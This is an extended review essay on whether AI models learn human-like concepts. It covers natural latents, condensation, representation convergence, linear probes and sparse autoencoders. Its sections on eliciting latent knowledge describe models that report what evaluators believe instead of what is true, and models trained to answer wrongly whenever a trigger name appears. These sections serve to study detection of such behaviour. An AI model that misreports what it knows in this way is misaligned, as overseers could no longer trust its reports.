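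A similar argument applies to the agent that switched from atomic to nuclear physics. Suppose any fragment of a diamond reveals what the others are made of. Then, if the new theory agrees with the old one about the fragments and explains what they have in common, it must still contain enough information to recover "carbon". Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use natural latents in this way to build concepts that will carry over into future theories.

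But the theorem only proves that a translation exists. Bob's latent could be a copy of X1 encrypted with a strong cipher. It would still mediate and determine Alice's latent, though she might never find out how. So a natural latent is present in the other agent's model, in the sense required for attaching a value to it, but it may be impossible to locate in practice.

### When a natural latent exists

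With two observations, an exact natural latent exists only if some function of X1 always equals some function of X2, and the observations are independent once we know that shared value. This condition is demanding, and two flips of Carol's coin fail it. They agree two-thirds of the time, so each is evidence about the other, but no feature of one flip always matches a feature of the other, except a trivial one such as "it was a flip". The bias still mediates between the flips and explains why they are related, but nobody can recover it from one flip, so there is no exact natural latent.

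With 2,000 flips in two batches, the bias is close to natural, but someone had to choose to group the flips that way. Wentworth and Lorell note that treating 1,000 die rolls as 1,000 separate observations gives a poor bound because the error grows with the number of observations. They say two batches of 500 probably do much better. Their theorem assumes that Alice and Bob already agree on how to divide the world into X1 and X2. Sterkenburg makes a similar complaint about clustering, that a person has to choose the objects before the algorithm can group them.

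The agents must also make the same predictions about X1 and X2. They may disagree about everything else, so the theorem could apply to a person and a machine that make the same predictions about how a cup will fall. It is less useful when a machine predicts much better than people do, which is when Christiano and his co-authors expect human categories to be hardest to find.

The natural abstraction hypothesis goes further than the theorem. It holds that an abstraction is a summary, usually a small one, of the information in one chunk of the world that is relevant far away. Wentworth thinks most human concepts are summaries of this kind, and that learners with many different designs will end up with roughly the same ones. *Natural Latents* gives two reasons to expect this convergence. A system with limited room to pass information along would tend to keep the smallest summary that still explains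 the connection between its observations, and a natural latent is the smallest mediator. A system that must cope with missing inputs would tend to track whatever many inputs reveal, and a natural latent is also the largest redundant variable. Wentworth and Lorell don't prove that learning works like this, and say that the question was not their main focus. They also point out that babies learn a new word from only a handful of examples, which they could hardly do unless they had narrowed down the possible meanings before hearing it.

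### Condensation

A natural latent is a single variable that all the observations share. Many concepts apply to only some of the things an agent observes, and Sam Eisenstat's 2025 theory of condensation allows for this. *Condensation* (Demski, 2025) explains the theory by imagining an information desk with a shelf of notebooks. Each notebook has tags for the questions it helps to answer. A visitor asks one or more questions at once, and the clerk fetches every notebook tagged for any of them. A set of notebooks is judged only by how much text the clerk has to fetch, and less is better.

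In the mathematical version, the answers to the questions are "given variables" and the notebooks are latent variables. The latents that share a tag must together contain enough information to reconstruct the variable the tag refers to. The score for a set of questions is the total entropy of the latents fetched, except that if the clerk fetches two latents and one has more tags, the one with fewer tags adds only the information not already in the other. The score cannot fall below the entropy of the answers. When it reaches that minimum for every set of questions, Eisenstat calls the result a perfect condensation.

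*Elementary condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) gives an example small enough to check by hand. A fair coin picks a topic, animals or tools. Each of three words is then "cat" or "dog" if the topic is animals, and "hammer" or "saw" if it is tools. The example contains 4 bits of information, one for the topic and one for each word. The table compares three ways to store them.

| Question asked | Minimum possible | Each word stored whole | Topic tagged 1, 2, 3 | Topic tagged 2, 3 only |
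| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Word 1 | 2 bits | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Words 1 and 2 | 3 bits | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Words 2 and 3 | 3 bits | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| All three words | 4 bits | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Storing each word whole wastes a bit whenever somebody asks about two words, because the clerk fetches the topic twice. Giving the topic the wrong tags wastes a bit only on questions that include word 1 and another word, because word 1 then needs its own copy of the topic. Of the schemes in the table, only the one that stores the topic once, with a tag for every word it is about, wastes nothing. The topic is also an exact natural latent here, because any word reveals it and the words are independent once we know it.

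Now suppose there are six words, and another coin decides whether all of them are in English or French. Words 1–3 share one topic and words 4–6 share another. No natural latent covers all six words. The language is redundant but doesn't mediate, since words 1 and 2 still share a topic. The language and both topics together mediate but aren't redundant, since word 1 carries no information about the second topic. Condensation handles this case with one notebook for the language, tagged with all six words, and one for each topic, tagged with that topic's three words. A natural latent corresponds to the special case in which all the observations share one notebook and every other notebook is private to a single observation.

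Eisenstat proved an agreement theorem for these systems. If two agents each have a perfect condensation of the same given variables, then for any set of tags, the latent with exactly those tags and all latents with those tags plus others, taken together, contain the same information in both systems. An approximate version covers agents whose scores are only close to the minimum.

The theorem allows two agents to agree on topic and language taken together without agreeing on topic by itself. In the six-word example, a second agent could replace the notebook for the first topic with one that records "animals if the text is English, tools if it is French", a category very like "grue". This notebook also takes one bit, and it works just as well once the clerk has fetched the language notebook too, so its score is perfect. A value attached to this notebook alone would apply to animals in English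 and tools in French.

Perfect condensation is also not always possible. Suppose the first two given variables are fair coins and the third records whether they match. Any two of these variables contain 2 bits and have no information in common, so no two should share a notebook. But then the clerk fetches 3 bits for all three variables, which together contain only 2. Whether someone is lying is somewhat like the third variable, because it depends on whether what they said matches what they believe, and neither reveals it alone. People evidently have the concept of lying, but the theory doesn't guarantee that different learners will share concepts like this.

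Demski's *Condensation and relevance* (2026) describes both *Natural Latents* and condensation as attempts to show that agents who agree on the existence of a few variables, such as the readings of scientific instruments, will come to share many abstract concepts. Neither theory explains where those initial variables come from.

*Research directions in condensation* (2026), a survey of open problems, gives an example of partial agreement between learners. A particle moves one step left or right every second. One learner summarises its path by its positions at certain times, and a second learner uses slightly different times. No concept in one system matches a single concept in the other, but a few of the second learner's concepts are usually enough to estimate any one of the first learner's. According to the survey, we should expect this few-to-one relation when the scales of the concepts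 overlap. For example, one can't tell the shape of a tree without some information about its branches.

### Applying the theories to language models

A language model seems to meet the theorem's conditions quite well, but so does raw text, so the theorem doesn't show that the model has organised what it read. If a long text is split in half, everything the model uses from the first half to predict the second is in the activations it computed on the first half. According to the model's own predictions, those activations therefore mediate between the halves, and anything a reader could work out from either half alone, such as the language of the text, must be recoverable from them. The raw text of the first half is also a mediator, so the same guarantee applies to it.

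*Concept Component Analysis* (2026) reaches a stronger conclusion by making stronger assumptions. It assumes that hidden concepts generate both the context and the next word, that the context almost completely determines those concepts, and that the possible next words are varied enough to tell the concepts apart. Under these conditions, each activation of a model trained to predict the next word is a weighted sum of the logarithms of the concepts' probabilities, plus a constant. Two models that met the conditions would therefore encode the same concepts, mixed in different proportions, and linear methods might be able to separate them. But this conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that the text has one true set of concepts behind it, which Quine's argument gives a reason to doubt.

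People working on condensation are cautious about applying it to language models. Demski warns that the theory takes no account of how much computation is needed, and that its rule for fetching notebooks is artificial and hard to justify except by its results. He thinks condensation could suggest better ways to extract features from a network, but doubts that it is a general theory of interpretability. *Research directions in condensation* calls for less artificial examples. In one of its own examples, each observation is the sum of two rolls of biased dice. It also says that the colours in an ordinary visual scene would probably not satisfy its main conditions.

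Kirchner tried the score on small networks. He trained a four-layer language model on the three-word data, and a weighted sum of its activations recovered the topic with perfect accuracy. The activations didn't directly show which words the topic was about, but he identified them correctly by measuring which words the topic was correlated with. On the opening words of children's stories, the score ranked a method that looks for rarely active features above one that looks for the directions of greatest variation, and both above random directions. The first two methods ranked in the opposite order on a task where the shared concept was a choice among 50 words.

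On random 12-token passages from the web, no method improved on storing every token separately by more than about 0.1 bits. Kirchner doesn't conclude that web text contains no shared concepts, because he used token positions as the given variables, and in a passage that starts at a random point, the fifth position, for example, has no particular role. With phrases or clauses as the given variables, the result might have been different. He also says he did not test the agreement theorem, which would require checking whether two good descriptions of the same data contain the same concepts. His trials are evidence that the score can be useful for comparing methods, but not that different learners agree.

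### Do trained networks converge?

Other researchers have compared networks directly, without a theory of what the concepts should be. In 2024, Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that as models improve, their internal representations converge because they approximate the same reality.

Their main measure compares which items two models represent as similar. Suppose we give 1,000 photographs to a vision model and their captions to a language model. For each item, we list the ten others with the nearest activations in each model. If the two lists share three items, that item scores 0.3, and the overall score is the average. Two unrelated models would score about 0.01 by chance. Huh and his co-authors found that scores rose as models got larger and performed better, even between vision models and language models. Wentworth and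 Lorell cite the work as evidence that modern networks largely converge.

Later work has weakened this evidence. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that making networks deeper or wider can raise their similarity scores without making the networks meaningfully more alike. They corrected for this with a permutation test, which compares each score with those obtained after shuffling the pairing between inputs. After the correction, most of the apparent convergence in the overall shape of the representations disappeared. Networks that process different kinds of data still showed significant similarity in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours were. They therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods.

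We should expect the disagreement about distances, since rescaling a network's neurons need not change its predictions. In principle, rescaling can also change which items are neighbours, so the agreement on neighbours was not guaranteed and is therefore more informative.

That agreement may be fairly coarse. According to *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), Koepke and colleagues found that the overlap between vision and language models falls sharply on larger sets of items if the number of neighbours compared stays fixed, but remains stable if that number grows in proportion. The ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1% of 1,000 items, but only the closest 0.01% of 100,000. So a vision model and a language model may both place a spaniel among the dogs but differ in which dogs they place closest to it. Coarse agreement might be enough for a category such as "dog". It's less reassuring for a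 category such as "damage", because a scratched car and a corrupted file both belong to it but may not be neighbours in any model.

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, object that even perfect alignment would not show what the models represent. They draw on a problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose a brain state usually occurs when someone sees a dog, but also when they see a horse in bad light. It might represent dogs and sometimes misfire, or it might correctly represent dogs-or-horses-in-bad-light, and correlation can't settle which. Likewise, if two networks respond in the same way to the same dogs and badly lit horses, they will be perfectly aligned, but we still won't be able to tell which category they represent.

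In the example of the diamond in the vault, two models could agree on every video in a test set because both track whether the diamond is there, or because both track whether it appears to be there. Landau and Keren think that what a state represents depends partly on how later parts of the system use it, so they recommend studying what a network's representations do in particular tasks. Steering the Othello network was a test of that kind. Landau and Keren don't deny that models develop similar useful structures, but they reject the inference that these structures therefore represent reality.

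### Comparisons with people

Two models can also be similar to each other but not to people. *Pixels over Symbols* (Bai, Lei and colleagues, 2026) compared networks with people on 12 visual memory tasks, with 20 participants per task. In a typical task, a person sees two pictures in turn and says whether they match in category, identity or position. The pictures showed cars, planes, boats, fruit, faces, animals, chairs and tables against natural backgrounds. Some networks received the pictures through a pretrained image model that stayed fixed. Others received an exact description of each object as a list of symbols and numbers.

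Bai and colleagues measured how closely the networks' responses correlated with people's across trials, so a network scored well if the same trials were hard for it as for people. The correlation was 0.199 higher for networks given pictures than for those given symbolic inputs (95% confidence interval 0.170 to 0.229), and higher in all 18 versions of the tasks. The symbolic networks could reach 93–99% accuracy, against 70–81% for those given pictures, so to make the comparison fair, the researchers used versions of the symbolic networks saved when their accuracy was closest to 80%.

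Even the best network tested agreed with people much less than people agreed with each other. Large vision-language models, some of which were more accurate than people, matched the human pattern less well than most of the smaller networks trained on the tasks with pictures. So a model that is highly accurate on a category may not find the same cases difficult as people do, and difficult cases are where a value attached to the category would be most likely to go wrong.

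In another experiment, the researchers took the sequence-processing weights of a network trained on symbols and fed them input from pictures. The network's responses became about as human-like as those of networks trained on pictures from the start. Most of the resemblance to human responses therefore came from the form of the input, including which pictures the image model already represented as similar.

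These tasks used concrete objects. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) studied abstract concepts such as justice, theory and availability, which have no single visible referent. They repeated experiments from cognitive science in which participants list the properties that a concept brings to mind. They conclude that language models anchor the meaning of such concepts differently from people, so a model may use these words fluently and still associate different things with them. Finding out whether this also happens inside models for moral concepts requires studies that look at those concepts directly.

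### The same world or the same data?

If models do converge to some extent, it may be because they learn about the same world or because they learn from the same people. Language models train on overlapping collections of human text. Vision models seem more independent, but people decided what to photograph, how to frame it and, in many cases, what caption to write. If a language model and a vision model agree about spaniels, both might have learned the category from people.

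Lupyan et al. (2026), in *How important is language for human-like intelligence?*, describe language as the product of many minds over many generations, so anyone who learns a language also learns abstractions that a culture has already worked out. They think a powerful enough learner, biological or artificial, can recover much of the structure of human thought this way. If they are right, that would explain why language models have human-like categories, but the models' agreement would then give little independent support to the idea that any learner would find the same ones. *An ontology of representations* generalizes this objection, arguing that current systems are converging on the statistics of the human-scale world, as filtered through human instruments and theories, and that a learner working at a different scale might find other categories.

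I think the objection is largely right about the existing evidence, though it doesn't show that the world contributes nothing. People's categories have been tested against the world, and a model that learns "water" from human text learns a category that helped people predict things. But we can't tell from the agreement between models how much of it is due to the world. It would help to compare models whose data have as little human selection in common as possible, for example one trained on text and another on unedited recordings from sensors that nobody aimed.

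For attaching values, it matters less at first why a model's categories agree with ours. A model that learned "person" from human text has a category people can recognise, which is what the task requires. The reason for the agreement matters more as models learn from things people didn't write, such as the results of their own experiments. If the structure of the world leads learners to our categories, a model should keep them as it learns more, or at least keep the information needed to recover them. We have less reason to expect a model to keep categories it has only because it imitated us, once other categories predict better.

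## What does a supervised probe show about a model's categories?

Someone who wants to attach a value to one category in one model can name the category, collect examples of it and train a probe to recognise them, without comparing that model with others. The Othello and grammatical-number experiments both used this method. However, the grammatical-number probe got its high score mostly by detecting sentence structure, so a high score may not mean that a probe has found the named category.

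### Fitting a probe

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) followed a typical procedure in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, with true statements as their category. They labelled short sentences, such as "The city of Paris is in France", 1 for true or 0 for false. They ran each sentence through a language model and recorded the activations at the final full stop. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 32 layers, the activations at each layer are a list of 4,096 numbers. They then fitted a probe to some of the sentences and tested it on others. The steps would be the same for nouns, medical hazards or moral concepts such as fairness.

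There are two common ways to do the fitting. Let h be the activations for one sentence and μ the average over all the training sentences. Logistic regression estimates

P(true | h) = σ(w · (h − μ)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here w · (h − μ) is a weighted sum of the activations, and σ turns it into a probability. Training adjusts the weights w to give the correct labels as much probability as possible. The resulting w is the "truth direction" for that layer.

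The other method, difference of means, needs no training:

w = μ₁ − μ₀,

where μ₁ is the average activation for the true sentences and μ₀ the average for the false ones. A new sentence counts as true if w · h is above some threshold.

The two methods usually give different directions. The linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models store concepts as directions, helps explain why. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) splits the hypothesis into two claims. Linear representation means that each feature of a text adds its own fixed vector to the activations, in proportion to the feature's strength. Linear accessibility means that some weighted sum of the activations recovers each feature's strength.

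Suppose a layer has two neurons, and that "cat" adds (1, 0) to their activations while "happy" adds (1, 1). A probe with weights (1, −1) detects cats perfectly, since it gives 1 for a cat, 0 for a happy text without a cat, and 1 for a happy cat. But (1, −1) is also two units of "cat" minus one unit of "happy", so steering the model by adding this direction makes the text more about cats and less happy.

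Difference of means gives (1, 0) in this example if texts about cats are happy as often as other texts. That is the right direction to add, but a poor detector, because it responds as strongly to a happy text without a cat as to a sad text about a cat. If 95% of the cat texts are happy and only 5% of the others are, difference of means gives (1.9, 0.9), which is one unit of "cat" plus 0.9 of "happy". So the best direction for reading a concept may not be the best one for changing it, and a skewed dataset can distort either. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) found in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* that difference-of-means directions had much more effect on a model's output than those from logistic regression.

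A linear probe can also fail on a feature that the model does store linearly. Suppose at most k of m possible features are active at once. Earlier results in compressed sensing imply that on the order of k log(m/k) neurons are enough to store the features if any decoding method is allowed. Garg and colleagues prove that for a linear probe to read them, the number of neurons must grow almost as fast as k². A failed linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a category is absent.

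### Why a perfect fit proves nothing

Researchers often have fewer examples than neurons, and then a probe can fit any labels at all. In 1965 Thomas Cover worked out how many ways of labelling N points a linear classifier with a threshold can fit in d dimensions. If the points are in general position, which rules out coincidences such as three points on one line in a plane, the number is

2 × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d)],

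where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. For four points in a plane this gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 possible labellings. With the corners of the rectangle used earlier to illustrate clustering, the two that fail are those that put diagonally opposite corners together.

When N is no more than d + 1, the sum includes every term and equals 2^N, the total number of labellings. So with 64 examples in 2,048 dimensions, a linear probe can fit all 2^64 labellings. We could label the sentences by flipping coins and still find a direction that separates them perfectly. Even with 4,098 examples, a probe could fit exactly half of all possible labellings.

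If the labels were assigned by coin flip, a probe trained on them would be right only about half the time on new sentences. High accuracy on held-out data therefore shows that the probe has found some pattern that continues beyond its training examples, though that pattern may have little to do with the category.

### Control tasks

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) showed how a probe can do well even on new sentences by memorising words. They studied probes that read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they made a control task that randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags and used the same tag wherever the word appeared. The probe can learn this task only by recognising each word and remembering its tag.

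A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random tags. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's two scores its selectivity, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the other. The more powerful probe gained only 0.1 points on the real task but was far better at memorising, so its high score is weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The probe on ELMo's first layer was slightly more accurate than the one on its second, but the probe on the second layer had higher selectivity, at 31.4 points compared with 26.0.

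Selectivity is an imperfect measure of the probe, though. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is an unnaturally simple exercise in memorising, because "love" always has the same tag, whereas in English it can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) repeated a control task on a model with random weights and found that accuracy fell substantially. Control-task accuracy therefore depends on the model's activations as well as on the probe's capacity to memorise.

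*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning would lead to success. Some positions in the reasoning succeed more often than others, so a probe could score well just by recognising the position. To control for this, the researchers shuffled the success labels among states at the same position. All 50 of the main probes beat their shuffled versions, by an average of about 0.28 in a Llama model and 0.26 in a Qwen model, on a score where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

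A similar control would help test the medical hazard probe, which might have been detecting whether a physician or a patient wrote each case. Researchers could shuffle the hazard labels separately within each source and retrain the probe. If the retrained probe scored nearly as well as the original, that would mean the original was mostly detecting the source.

### New kinds of input

A control only rules out explanations that somebody has thought of, but testing a probe on a different kind of input can reveal others. Poulis and colleagues took probes trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones like "The city of Paris is not in Australia", measuring how often a probe ranked a true sentence above a false one. In layers 4 to 10, the probes scored almost perfectly on the original kind of sentence and close to zero on the negated kind, ranking nearly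 every negated pair the wrong way round. A probe that detected whether the city and the country belong together would produce the same pattern. In the middle layers, the probes began to work on both kinds.

Researchers have reached different conclusions about how far truth probes transfer. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that, in capable models, probes trained on simple statements also worked on logical variations of those statements and on short question answering. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes failed to transfer between markedly different tasks, and that probes trained on different tasks had little in common.

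The choice of tasks and layers may explain much of the disagreement. In tests by Poulis and colleagues, probes could first read truth in early to middle layers for recalled facts, but only in much later layers for arithmetic and for counting how many listed cities were in a given country. Probes transferred less well as the number of reasoning steps grew, and telling the model to judge correctness changed the directions they found. So the model may have a fairly unified category of "true" for recalled facts, but one that doesn't cover everything people call true.

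Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, give a formula for how well a probe will transfer. Suppose we train a probe to tell squares from circles using only red shapes, then test it on blue ones. Let α be the cosine of the angle between the square–circle direction for red shapes and the one for blue shapes, so that α is 1 if they are parallel and 0 if they are at right angles. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the error on blue shapes is about

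Φ(−αs),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and s is half the distance between the average blue square and the average blue circle, divided by the spread of the scores. If s is 2, the error is 2% for parallel directions, 16% when α is 0.5 and 50% at right angles. When α is negative, the probe does worse than guessing, as the early-layer truth probes did on negated sentences.

### Present, a category, or in use

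People may take an accurate probe as evidence that the activations carry a distinction, that the model treats it as a category, or that the model uses it. High accuracy on new data, with suitable controls, is evidence that the activations carry the distinction. It is much weaker evidence that the model treats the distinction as a category, because the researcher chose the category and supplied the labels.

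The philosopher Zina Ward (2026), in *Natural Kinds and Machine Learning*, warns against confusing supervised classification with scientific classification. Her example is neuroscientists' dispute over whether distinct male and female brains exist. *Because the machine can discriminate* describes how machine learning revived the claim that they exist, by giving its supporters a method that seemed truly categorical. Ward argues that both sides rely on implausible assumptions about kinds. She concludes that male and female brains are not natural kinds under cluster theories such as Boyd's.

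A classifier can succeed even if the categories it separates are not natural kinds. Suppose scientists take 100 independent measurements of each brain, and the male and female averages for each measurement differ by 0.3 standard deviations. A classifier that uses one measurement is right 56% of the time, but one that uses all 100 is right 93% of the time. But knowing that a brain is male still lets us guess which side of the midpoint between the two averages any one measurement falls on with only 56% accuracy. A natural kind such as gold should let us infer membership from properties and properties from membership, but a classifier only has to do the first.

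A supervised probe can combine thousands of a language model's activations. It could probably learn to recognise "footwear under $100", since a model that handles product descriptions well must represent both the item and its price. This wouldn't show that the model itself uses cheap shoes as a category. To test that, researchers could train the model on a new fact about some members of the category and check whether it applies the fact to the others. Ward also thinks that some unsupervised methods, used cautiously, could help identify natural kinds.

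Many philosophers think that a model represents a distinction only if it uses that distinction. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) describes a representation as an internal component whose function is to carry information about something outside the system and so produce suitable behaviour. It distinguishes the vehicle, such as a direction in activation space, from the content, such as cats. A supervised probe identifies a possible vehicle and, through its labels, a possible content. Showing that the vehicle has that function requires intervening on the model.

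One common intervention is ablation, which removes a direction ŵ of length 1 from the activations while the model runs:

h′ = h − (h · ŵ)ŵ.

After ablating what a probe reads, researchers often conclude that the model needed the information if it then does much worse, and that it didn't if its performance stays the same. Jiang (2026) argues in *Refit the Probe* that neither conclusion follows. Suppose two neurons both record whether a sentence is true, and the probe reads the first. Ablation sets that neuron to zero, but a new probe can read the second. If later layers read the first neuron, the model fails even though the information is still there. If they read the second, its performance doesn't change even though it depends on the information.

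Jiang found both patterns in small models trained on tasks such as counting open brackets. In one model, ablating the probe's direction removed close to a third of the task accuracy, but a new probe trained on the ablated activations was still perfectly accurate. He then removed directions repeatedly until no linear probe could do better than chance. This reduced the accuracy of two pretrained models by 71% and 89% in relative terms, compared with under 3% for removing the same number of random directions. In the pretrained models, the layer where a probe worked best was not the layer where removal reduced accuracy the most. The method can't remove information that a model encodes nonlinearly, so a model could keep its accuracy after the removal and still depend on the category.

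Steering can show that the model responds to a direction, but the change may go through a pathway that is normally inactive, as earlier work that Jiang discusses has shown. The evidence is best when removing the information stops the behaviour and changing it alters the behaviour in the expected way.

### What is true and what people would say

Even a category that passes all these tests might be the wrong one. Christiano and his co-authors call the two reporters in their diamond example the direct translator and the human simulator. In their more detailed account, the AI and the person each understand the vault through a network of variables linked by probabilities. The person has a variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the vault" or "in a robber's pack". The AI might instead have a variable for what is at each point in space. The direct translator checks those points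 to work out the value of the person's variable. The human simulator uses only the actions and the video to work out what a person who saw them would conclude.

Both reporters pass training if the labels are always correct. If the people who label the data make mistakes, the human simulator does better because it reproduces those mistakes. A probe trained on human labels faces the same problem when the model represents both what is true and what people would think. A linear probe may also be unable to check every point in space for a diamond, because it only computes a weighted sum. It could therefore find what people would think even if the model represents whether the diamond is there just as definitely.

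Friedl, Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues (2026) proved a version of this for training with feedback in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. If the evaluator, whether a person or a system, makes mistakes that an AI can learn to predict, every AI that performs optimally will report what the evaluator believes. If the feedback is perfect in training but would contain mistakes elsewhere, a training method that depends only on behaviour can't guarantee an honest AI. The proof assumes that the AI and its developers describe the world with the same variables, so the difficulty remains even when their ontologies match. It doesn't cover methods that examine the model's internals, and Friedl and colleagues suggest interpretability as one possible way forward.

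The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a proposal that uses pairs of cases with identical video. In one case the diamond is safe, and in the other somebody has stolen it and hacked the camera. A human simulator has to answer the same way in both, so the proposal would reward reporters whose answers depend on what is happening to the diamond. Someone would still need to check that the answers change for the right reason.

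Mallen and colleagues tested whether probes could recover the truth when a model had learned to give wrong answers. They trained 96 models to answer correctly in most prompts but make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared. In the addition task, they trained the model to accept a sum in "Bob" prompts only if its first digit was one too high. The researchers then trained probes on prompts without "Bob" and tested them on prompts with it. A probe that had learned to predict the model's output would make the same errors as the model on the "Bob" prompts.

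The best method mostly kept giving the correct answers. On a scale where 0% matches a probe trained to predict Bob's answers and 100% matches one trained on correct answers, it scored 89%, or 75% when the training questions were easy and the test questions were hard. Probes on middle layers gave correct answers most reliably, while those on later layers sometimes matched the model's output instead. This is good evidence that a model can represent the correct answer while giving another one. But the experiment only separated truth from the model's output. It did not separate truth from human belief, because people could answer all the training questions correctly.

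Another approach avoids human labels. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search, which gives the model each question once with "Yes" after it and once with "No". It looks for a direction that assigns the two versions probabilities that add up to 1, with neither near one half. The hope was that few things in a model besides truth would behave like this.

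Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, 2023) proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy the method equally well. For example, a probe could give the "Yes" version of a question probability 1 and the "No" version 0 if the question has an even number of letters, and the reverse if the number is odd. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and neither is near one half, so the method's penalty is zero. When they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about film reviews, the method often detected the added word and did no better than chance on the reviews. When they added a character's opinion of each review, it detected the opinion. Without labels, the method finds whatever stands out most, which could easily be what somebody believes.

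Some later experiments bear more directly on human belief. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) trained one probe for truth and another to distinguish false claims that people of a past era believed from other false claims. The two directions were nearly at right angles, so the truth probe was not just detecting what people of that era would have endorsed. This result is encouraging, but texts written since then explain that these old beliefs were wrong. A human simulator would cause trouble by copying mistakes that people still make, which text would not identify as mistakes.

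*Believe It or Not* (2025) gave models false facts, either in the prompt or through further training, and then applied truth probes. On multiple-choice questions, the probes tended to classify the false facts as true. A person would have labelled those statements false, so here the probes followed the model rather than human opinion. The results for chat conversations are harder to interpret, because the probes also classified many of the false statements as true in the original model. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports a similar effect within a conversation. A probe was fitted after Qwen2.5-7B's first answer and then left unchanged. Its output moved with the answer the model held after the user replied.

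These results suggest that truth probes often pick up something closer to what the model currently accepts than to what people believe, but they don't show that this is the model's best estimate of the facts. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* warns that truth probes may track coherence or likelihood, and *Probing the Geometry of Truth* says that they probably capture the overlap between widely accepted beliefs and objective facts. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) adds that correct labels may be the wrong training data for finding out what a model knows, because a true statement is labelled "true" even if the model has no idea whether it is.

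Many tests leave out the most informative cases, those in which the model's belief is false. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), for example, defines a model's default belief as what it says consistently as an ordinary assistant with no reason to lie, then discards the questions on which that answer is wrong. This makes sense for testing whether probes can recover a belief during role-play, but it leaves only questions on which the model agrees with the facts.

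A better test for a human simulator would use questions that experts can answer but non-expert labelers often can't. Researchers could train a probe on the labelers' correct answers, then test it on questions they got wrong. A direct translator would agree with the experts whenever the model represented the correct answer, while a human simulator would repeat the labelers' mistakes.

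## What does dictionary learning find when no categories are given?

A probe can only look for a category that somebody has already named. Dictionary learning needs only the model's activations. It builds a long list of directions, called a dictionary, such that adding a few of them in the right amounts approximates any activation. Many researchers have hoped that these directions would be the model's own categories. If they are, someone could read through the dictionary to see whether it includes anything like "harm" or "person", without choosing categories in advance.

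### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

The list has to be long because a model seems to use far more concepts than it has neurons. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, computes 768 numbers at each layer, so it has room for only 768 directions at right angles to one another. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent more concepts than this by using directions that are only nearly at right angles. The concepts then interfere with one another, but only slightly as long as few are present at a time.

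Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, tested part of this idea on a network that processes images. They gave it a picture of an elephant, a picture of a pink ball and a picture of both. Adding the elephant's activations to the ball's gave roughly the activations for the combined picture. Adding activations also worked with photographs of a dog and a cat. Adding the pixels of two pictures instead produces a blurry mixture.

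If an activation is a sum of a few directions from a long list, it is sometimes possible to work out which ones. Klindt and colleagues argue that this could recover the real variables that generate a network's data. Their argument assumes, among other things, that such variables exist and that only a few are active at once.

The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train on the activations of a larger one. It has an encoder and a decoder:

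f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here x is the larger model's activations. The encoder turns them into f, which has one number for each dictionary feature, and ReLU replaces any negative number with zero. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its number and adds up the results, which gives the reconstruction x̂. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_m).

The squared distance measures how far the reconstruction is from the original. The rest is the L1 penalty, which grows with the feature values and so pushes most of them to zero on any given text. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. All the directions have length 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by making the directions longer and the feature values smaller. Many newer SAEs have no penalty. A TopK SAE, for example,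 keeps the k largest feature values and sets the others to zero.

### Where human categories come back in

The features of a trained SAE are numbered but not named. To name one, a researcher reads the passages on which it is most active and guesses what they have in common. Large dictionaries have too many features to name by hand, so language models now write and test most of the descriptions. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, scored each description by how well it separated 100 passages on which the feature was active from 100 on which it wasn't. For dictionaries of about 33,000 features on Pythia-160M, a small open language model, the average score was 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1.

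The name is therefore a human category that fits the feature's examples fairly well. Even a name with a high score is weak evidence that the model learned that category. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing, and some of the feature descriptions still scored highly. This is probably because a random network's activations still depend on its input words, so a feature can respond to a recognisable group of words.

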